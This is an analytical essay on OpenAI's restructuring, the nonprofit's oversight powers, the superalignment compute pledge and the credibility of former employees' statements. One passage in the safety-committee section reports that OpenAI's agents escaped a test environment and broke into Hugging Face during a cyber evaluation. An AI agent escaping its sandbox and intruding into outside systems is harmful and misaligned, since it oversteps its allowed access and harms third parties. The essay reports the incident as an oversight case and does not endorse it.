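However, critics can use that defence even for a bad warning, because they can say they prevented any harm that does not occur. A fairer test is whether somebody with better information examined the danger separately. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the transaction for a year with her own lawyers and financial adviser. Her office describes the original proposal as one that would "remove the current nonprofit entity from overseeing the for-profit activities". This confirms that the signatories had read the December plan correctly, but not that OpenAI would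 have behaved worse as a result, which the attorney general did not need to establish to object.

In the letter's table, the signatories expected the restructuring to remove the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI, and it removed both. Their forecast about the caps shows little foresight, because it came from press reports. They wrote "Unknown" for the independent board and the stop-and-assist commitment, so they were not wrong when those two survived in whole or in part.

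In May, the organisers warned that profit would no longer come second "by default". The final terms put the mission first only on safety and security, so the warning came true for the PBC's other decisions. Not For Private Gain had asked for the mission to come first in all of the PBC's decisions.

The twelve former employees predicted that OpenAI would lose credibility on its stop-and-assist promise once the nonprofit became an ordinary shareholder. The nonprofit did not become one, so the prediction is still untested.

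### What caused the change

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees in May that the board had decided "after hearing from civic leaders and having discussions with" the offices of the two attorneys general. In October Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with those offices. According to Delaware's blunter account, OpenAI moved to the new plan after "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general.

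Each side had a reason to credit the attorneys general. Elected officials like to take credit for winning concessions, and OpenAI would rather be seen as listening to regulators than as giving in to Musk or its own former staff. But their accounts agree on the main point, and the explanation makes sense because either attorney general could have sued to block the deal.

Neither account mentions former employees. Some may have been among the "civic leaders", but OpenAI did not name any. The twelve's brief was one of several possible influences on the reversal, which came 24 days after they filed it. Delaware had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 and California since December, and a coalition of nonprofits had petitioned California on 9 April. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which urged them to reject the later plan for a $100 billion stake, followed up on earlier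 correspondence.

Part of the solution also seems to predate the former employees' campaign. In its May update, Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. The newspaper suggested that the aim was to fend off an unwanted takeover such as Musk's, a motive unrelated to former staff. The final terms include a very similar device, the Class N stock.

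What the attorneys general obtained resembles what the letter writers requested, and this is the best argument that the letters had influence. The May update asked for a duty to the mission in the PBC's certificate and for the power to dismiss its directors. Both appear in the final terms, though the duty is narrower. Yet government lawyers could have found the same duty in the old company's operating agreement. OpenAI's lawyers told California about the power to dismiss directors only three days after the update, which left little time for the update to have influenced them. Only one of the five people who wrote the update, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI.

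OpenAI's lawyers had certainly read the twelve former employees' brief, because they cited it to California that month. That shows the company took notice of former staff, but not that it changed its plan because of them. After the restructuring, the organisers thanked former employees alongside the nonprofit coalition, other advocates and the attorneys general's staff, but did not claim that any of them had a separate effect. The best place to look for evidence of such an effect would be the attorneys general's correspondence and their drafts of the conditions. Until those are public, one can say only that the former employees probably added to the pressure.

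### Whether nonprofit control survived

Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" and claimed that OpenAI now had the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had wanted to keep the safety mission above the PBC's financial interests, preserve the nonprofit's control and ensure it was treated fairly. She made a more careful case than Taylor, pointing to the appointment power, the mission-only rule on safety and the committee's authority to halt a release. These are substantial powers that a normal company doesn't have.

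The organisers agreed that the result substantially improved on the December plan, but called it "a significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control, when it managed the business itself. Hedley described the mission-only rule as one of two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Tyler Whitmer, another organiser, discussed the result on a podcast, and 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* summarises his view as a "poignant loss" over AGI but a significant win for safety compared with the "flagrant misappropriation" that OpenAI had first proposed.

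Much of this disagreement comes from what each side compared the deal with. The attorneys general were deciding whether to accept it, so they compared it with what OpenAI had proposed, and by that standard the nonprofit kept control. The organisers also compared it with the control the nonprofit already had, which OpenAI weakened by that measure.

The organisers' strongest objection concerns the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the PBC's. When the restructuring closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. To remove the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, the nonprofit's directors would mostly have to remove themselves. If they were loyal mainly to the PBC, the organisers argued, the appointment power would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The attorneys general responded with annual training on the directors' separate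 duties and a requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Training might clear up confusion about those duties, but it would do little to stop a director who understands them from favouring the company.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever made the company follow its values. This claim is too strong, because the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although it could not keep him from returning. But Weissman was right that the nonprofit's formal powers prove little about its control unless it uses them.

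### The safety committee's record in 2026

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's trial on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

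This is sworn, first-hand testimony from the person who runs the committee, and it answers part of Weissman's objection. But Kolter had an interest in showing that his committee worked, and in the quoted testimony he did not name the models, say how long the delays lasted, explain what worried the committee or give any dates. The committee had its main powers from September 2024, so one or both requests may have come before the restructuring. The committee's minutes would show whether it stopped a release the company wanted or only asked for time the company was happy to give.

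The committee's part in the year's most serious incident is less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

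Those were safety and security decisions, so the rule that only the mission counts should have applied to any that the PBC's directors made. The organisers rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that rule because of this and other incidents. The evidence for that rating is thin, because carelessness can cause an incident like this without anyone putting profit first, and employees, not directors, made the daily decisions. A more direct question about oversight is whether anybody told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The organisers could not find out, and OpenAI said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

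In August OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra, a model it thought might have reached a critical level of cyber capability, until the work met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The pause shows the company was willing to slow down, at least for a few weeks. It does not show that the nonprofit used its power, because the organisers attribute the pause to the company and mention no order from the committee in their account.

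The committee may also lack the means to use that power well. Its members are part-time directors, and the organisers found no public sign of staff assigned to help them. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor testified at the trial that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit doesn't have to do, but his description still fits poorly with the committee's power to stop a release.

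OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but had not done so by September. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

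## Collective and individual statements compared for reliability

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of its computing power on learning to control future AI systems. A departing researcher later complained that his team had been short of computing power. Unnamed colleagues told a reporter that OpenAI had never kept the promise, and the signatories of the April 2025 letter repeated the charge. People made much the same complaint individually, anonymously and as a group, so it is a good case for comparing the three kinds of statement.

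### The computing pledge, from announcement to accusation

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to solve the problem of control. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to the effort over four years. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike was pleased with the offer, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

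The promise was smaller than it sounds because it applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had ten times as much by 2027, the promised amount would be 2% of the total.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and explained why in posts on X. CNN (2024) quoted him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". As the team's co-leader, he would have known this first-hand. But he gave no figures, and he did not say in this passage that OpenAI had broken its pledge. The Decoder drew that conclusion, recalling the 20% pledge and adding, "Apparently, that promise was not kept." This was a reasonable guess, though a team can run short of compute for months while the company is still on course to meet a four-year target.

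Most of the evidence comes from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which Fortune published four days after Leike's posts. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. They said it got far less through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and Mira Murati was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

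One of the sources said that OpenAI had never settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The sources also disagreed about timing. Five supported Leike's account and said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another said the team had faced the problem from the beginning.

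Other outlets quickly picked up the story. Quartz described what had happened "according to reports", although the details came from Kahn's article, which it also named. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* relied on a separate TechCrunch article, whose source may have been one of Kahn's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, said in a podcast interview that June that OpenAI had not kept the commitment. Unlike Kahn's sources, he was named, but readers can't tell whether he was also one of those half-dozen people.

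Eleven months later, the signatories of the April letter, Not for Private Gain, wrote that OpenAI had "reneged on its promise" to give 20% of its computing resources to "the team tasked with ensuring AGI's safety". They cited only an article by Kahn, and left out the words "sources say" from its headline. They also omitted that the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, and described compute promised for work on a problem as if it had been promised to one team.

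*The OpenAI Files* added little. Its front page quotes Leike on safety and "shiny products" but not on compute, and the publishers' press release from the Tech Oversight Project refers generally to "multiple failures to live up to past safety commitments".

No new information appeared until 2026, when *The New Yorker* reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team had received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. This is the first published figure for what the team received. It would be stronger evidence if the magazine got it from records or from people Kahn had not interviewed.

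### Whether OpenAI broke the pledge

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman had replied to Leike on X, thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Their reply, as Kahn reported it, did not address the 20%.

OpenAI gave a fuller answer that summer, after five senators wrote to Altman. In the letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, they asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was spending. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV reproduced,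 referring to "safety efforts across the entire company". In his answer on the pledge, Kwon gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far.

The 2023 announcement gives Kwon some support, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But it expected them to contribute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety. Testing an upcoming chatbot for dangerous abilities, for example, is safety work but does little to solve that problem. Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a category so broad that a company could use it to meet almost any target.

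OpenAI could have been on schedule even if the sources are right that the team never got close to 20%. A little over ten months of the four years had passed between the announcement and the closure of the team. If OpenAI had used the compute at an even rate, it would have used about 4% of its July 2023 total by then.

If *The New Yorker*'s 1% to 2% is a share of the same total, the team was receiving compute at between a quarter and half of that pace. That would fit a plan to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. But OpenAI closed the team in its first year, so it could have followed such a plan only if other teams took over the problem and received the compute.

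The accounts are good evidence that OpenAI refused the superalignment team compute it asked for, and that the team received much less than the announcement led people to expect. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because the four-year period it covers does not end until July 2027. "Reneged" was too strong a word for what Kahn's sources could show. OpenAI could answer the question by releasing its quarterly compute budgets, provided it separated work on superintelligence from other safety work.

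### Other departure posts

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI readiness team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving. According to Fortune (2024), he said OpenAI was breaking up the team and moving its staff to other teams, with the economic researchers going to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage also wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

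His statement about the team is first-hand and easy to check. His statement about readiness is a judgement, but his job was to study the question. It is also more believable because he applied it to the whole industry, and someone trying to damage OpenAI would have had little reason to include its competitors.

Rosie Campbell, who had been on Brundage's team, posted a farewell at the end of November. She wrote that now that the team had closed and he had left, she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside, and that some changes over the previous year had unsettled her. In court in May 2026, she gave the same reason for leaving.

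The date of her post makes her testimony more credible. She wrote it more than four months before she signed the brief in Musk's lawsuit, and before OpenAI had published its restructuring plan, so she can't have invented this reason to help Musk's case. Leike's posts have the same advantage over the brief and the April letter, which were written to win an argument that had already started.

Praise in a departure post is much weaker evidence than criticism. People who are leaving want to stay on good terms with their colleagues, and in May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened the equity of anyone who criticised it. When Sutskever left that month, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, although he had earlier voted to dismiss Altman and had given the board memos about Altman's conduct.

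Individual statements can also mix what a person saw with what they inferred. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) relies mainly on Daniel Kokotajlo for its claim that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. He could count departures among people he had worked with but could only suspect why each had left.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true before hearing any witnesses, and each witness would assert it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. These numbers are illustrative. One witness's assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

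You use the ratio by multiplying it by the odds. A 30% chance means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of about 1.29, or a probability of 56%.

If five witnesses are independent, their ratios multiply:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds rise to about 104, and the probability to 99%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all five are repeating one common source, which is itself only as reliable as a single witness. The ratio becomes:

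(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 3.4

That gives a probability of 59%, so the four extra witnesses have added three percentage points.

| Witnesses who assert the claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 56% |
| Two, independent | 9 | 79% |
| Five, independent | 243 | 99% |
| Five, with a 10% chance of a common source | 6.4 | 73% |
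| Five, with a 50% chance of a common source | 3.4 | 59% |

Even a small doubt about independence greatly weakens the evidence from several witnesses. With a 10% chance of a common source, five witnesses provide weaker evidence than two who are certainly independent. Even if the claim were true, five independent witnesses would all speak up only about 8% of the time, while five people repeating one source would do so 60% of the time. Their agreement is therefore evidence that they share a source. If the chance of a common source starts at 50%, it rises to about 89% once all five have spoken, even if the claim is true.

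The model is crude because real witnesses usually depend on one another only in part, and some common sources are very reliable. If five people had all read OpenAI's compute budget, their agreement would be strong evidence, about as strong as the budget itself.

The philosopher Erik Olsson argued in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement between witnesses makes a claim more probable only if they are at least partly independent and each has some credibility alone. If the witnesses know nothing about the subject, their agreement doesn't make the claim more probable, even if there are thousands of them.

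In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann consider a reader who is unsure about both a claim and the reliability of the witnesses. When independent witnesses agree on something surprising, the reader should become more confident in both. Agreement on a specific detail has a greater effect than agreement on a vague one, because it is less likely to happen by chance. If two former employees independently remembered McGrew delivering the refusals, their agreement would raise confidence more than if both said OpenAI neglected safety.

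Bovens and Hartmann also found an exception to the usual preference for varied sources. Several consistent reports from one doubtful source can be worth more than reports from several doubtful sources, because the consistency is a reason to trust the source. But this holds only if an unreliable source would have given inconsistent answers, as a faulty instrument might. Someone repeating a newspaper article will be consistent whether or not the article is right.

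Kahn's sources do fairly well by these standards. They had probably learned of many of the refusals in the same conversations, so they were not fully independent. But they disagreed about when the trouble began, which suggests they had not simply agreed on a story. The April signatories added nothing to this evidence by citing Kahn, because everything they asserted about the pledge depended on his article.

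### Counting people once

Because five people signed both the brief and the April letter, the two documents represent 17 former employees, not 22.

| Signed | Former employees |
|---|---|
| Both documents | Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Sastry |
| The brief only | Campbell, Chowdhury, Markov, Ngo, Saunders, Wainwright, Wu |
| The April letter only | Aaronson, Hedley, Lowe, Stiennon, Tondwalkar |

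The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 adds to the overlap. Eleven of its signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, which brings the number of signatures across the three documents to 33. But of the five who gave their names, all except Daniel Ziegler also signed the brief. The three documents therefore have 18 named signatories from OpenAI and up to six anonymous ones, some of whom may have signed under their own names later. Leike and Brundage signed none of the three, so their posts add two people to the total.

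The seventeen also chose to take part. If only 5% of 500 former employees shared a mistaken belief about the company, an organiser could still find 25 people to sign a statement asserting it. Readers of the April letter do not know how many people the organisers approached or how many declined, so they can infer little from the number of signatures about what former staff in general believed.

This is less of a problem for claims that a signatory could check personally. If someone says OpenAI closed her team, it hardly matters how many others signed.

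### The staff letter of November 2023

The largest collective statement by OpenAI employees supported Altman. After the board dismissed him, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter that accused the directors of lacking competence and judgement. The signatories demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and threatened to leave for Microsoft. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) gives the count as 745 of 770, or 97%.

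This letter's signers far outnumber the seventeen, but few could have known whether the board was right about Altman. The directors had said that he was "not consistently candid" with them and had not explained further, so an engineer who had never attended a board meeting had no way to judge the claim. The letter is excellent evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but it does little to establish whether he had misled the directors.

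The 2023 employee letter calling for Sam Altman's return is not clear evidence that the staff trusted him, because the signatories did not all want that outcome for the same reason. Campbell signed to keep OpenAI from falling apart, Sutskever signed after voting for the dismissal, and others had shares to sell.

A made-up example shows how little can be learned from a signature when almost everyone signs. Suppose that 16% of the staff had serious doubts about Altman, and that 85% of them signed anyway, along with 99% of everyone else. That would produce 745 signatures, the reported number. Staff without doubts would be only 1.2 times as likely to sign as staff with them, but staff with doubts would be fifteen times as likely to refuse.

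Fast Company Middle East reported that Leike's name was not on the letter, and suggested that his problems with Altman dated from before the dismissal. Some people will have missed the letter for ordinary reasons, such as being on leave. But if Leike chose not to sign, he resisted a lot of pressure from his colleagues, which makes it less likely that his posts six months later merely reflected the mood around him. That choice would also mean he may have been a critic of Altman before his team's compute problems got worse. His account would then need support from other people, and Kahn's sources provided some.

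In 2025, the financial pressure was mostly against signing. Employees in 2023 could protect the value of their shares by signing, whereas Markov, by his own account, put much of his savings at risk. Former employees may still feel social pressure to sign, however. AI safety is a small field in which people know one another, and signing may have been easier than explaining to a friend why they hadn't.

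### What people gain and lose by writing together

A group can afford legal advice that one departing employee often can't. Lawrence Lessig represented the twelve, and several law professors signed the April letter. Lawyers ask for the basis of a claim and remove statements that could expose their clients to a lawsuit. Members of a group can also correct one another, so they are more likely to catch a false memory before publication than one person writing a hasty post on X.

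Groups also tend to cite sources. A reader of the April letter can quickly trace the claim about compute to Kahn, see that his sources were anonymous, and notice that the signatories overstated the pledge. Readers cannot check Leike's posts this way because he cited only his own experience.

Speaking as a group also gives critics some protection. The people who spoke to Kahn withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Singling out one critic among twelve is harder for a company, and retaliating against all of them would attract more attention. This protection has limits, since OpenAI later used a subpoena to seek the names of former employees who had spoken to the compiler of The OpenAI Files.

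The collective statements are less detailed than the individual ones. In a podcast interview quoted by the Sun Journal, William Saunders said he had noticed a pattern of rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date" for a product. He later signed the brief, but press accounts of it don't mention this observation. The brief's prediction about OpenAI cutting corners is much more general than his earlier statement.

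Legal review probably causes some of this loss. Twelve people with confidentiality duties are safest relying on public documents, and sentences based on those rarely contain anything new. They also have to agree on the text. If Kahn's sources had written a joint letter, they would have had to choose one date for the start of the compute shortage or leave the date out. Readers would not have learned that the sources disagreed, which is a useful sign of their independence.

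A joint text also makes it hard to tell who knows what, as with the brief's account of the staff meeting in late 2020. The twelve could have avoided this and kept the advantages of a group by attaching a short declaration from each person who attended, written without consulting the others.

A collective statement deserves more trust than a departure post mainly when its evidence is a document that the group has found and cited accurately, or when several members give separate first-hand accounts. If the group only endorses what one person or newspaper has said, the original source is better to read.

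### How a court would treat the same statements

American courts have rules for some of these problems. Under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness may testify about something only if there is enough evidence that they have personal knowledge of it. This requirement is easy to meet, and the witness's own testimony can be enough. But a lawyer can ask the witness "How do you know?" about each claim, and nobody asked the brief's signatories that question until Campbell gave evidence.

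Courts generally exclude hearsay because the person who made the statement outside court was usually not under oath, and the other side cannot cross-examine them. When one such statement contains another, Rule 805 requires a separate justification for admitting each.

If Musk's lawyers had wanted to prove that OpenAI refused the superalignment team's requests for compute, they could have called Leike to testify about his requests. They could probably also have used what McGrew told the team, because the rules of evidence treat an executive's statements about his work as the company's own when an opponent offers them. Kahn's article would not have been enough, since he was repeating what unnamed people had told him outside court. The April letter is one step further from those sources, because its signatories were repeating Kahn.

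The law treats an employee's statement as the employer's own only if the employee made it while still working there, and Leike wrote in his posts that his last day had been the day before. Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay posts that had the same date and were almost certainly his.

OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would be far easier to use than former employees' statements. Courts admit records that a business routinely keeps, on the theory that it needs them to be accurate. Common sense supports the same ranking here, since an allocation table from early 2024 would be better evidence than any number of recollections.

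A reader should sometimes give a statement more credit than a court would, because a judge has to decide whether a jury may hear it at all, while a reader can give it a little weight. Kahn knew who his sources were and could ask how they knew what they told him, and six people are unlikely to invent similar stories. His article deserves less trust than sworn testimony from the same people, but much more than none.

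Amicus briefs can get around these protections. In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), Allison Orr Larsen, a law professor at William & Mary, examined factual claims that US Supreme Court justices had taken from amicus briefs between 2008 and 2013. She argued that the justices were relying on untested claims that advocates had made late in a case. Some of those advocates supported these claims with unpublished material or studies they had paid for themselves.

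Larsen was mainly concerned with general facts about the world, such as whether violent video games harm children. A judge can at least look for other research on that. The twelve former employees offered facts about private meetings at one company. They were better placed to know their facts than most of the advocates Larsen describes, but no judge could look those facts up. Larsen's argument supports Gonzalez Rogers's decision to refuse the brief. It also explains why Campbell's testimony was worth more than her signature, since OpenAI's lawyers could question her when she testified.

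### What kinds of claim the former employees made

Few claims in the collective documents concern specific safety procedures. According to press accounts, the signatories of the brief wrote about nonprofit control, recruitment, Altman's assurances and the Charter, and described no particular test or review. Two of the six criticisms in the April letter concern testing, and both come from newspapers. The OpenAI Files repeats the *Washington Post*'s account of the hurried tests of GPT-4o. Campbell's testimony about the release of GPT-4 in India is more specific, but she gave it as an individual witness a year later.

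This is partly because the audience was a judge and two attorneys general, who were considering whether OpenAI could change its legal structure and did not need to know how it tested its models. Confidentiality duties probably explain much of the rest. Outsiders still have the same difficulty. In September 2026 the organisers at Not For Private Gain acknowledged that much of the information relevant to the nonprofit's oversight of the company was not public. The number of former employees who objected to the restructuring is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's safety tests are any good.

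The most reliable form of statement depends on what kind of claim it contains:

| Kind of claim | Example | Whose statement is most useful | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The superalignment team was sometimes short of compute | A named person who was there, or several who give separate accounts | Compute budgets and requests from the time |
| Document | Exit papers threatened vested equity | Anyone who quotes the document accurately; groups often cite more carefully | The full text, with dates and signatures |
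| Motive | OpenAI's leaders used the Charter as a "smoke screen" | A person to whom the leaders explained their reasons; extra signatures add little | Private messages from when they made the decision |
| Prediction | Shareholders would push OpenAI to cut corners on safety | People with relevant expertise who reached the same view separately | A specific forecast with a date, checked against what happened |
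| Legal conclusion | Giving up control would exceed the nonprofit's legal powers | Lawyers who know charity law, whether or not they worked at OpenAI | A court ruling on the question |
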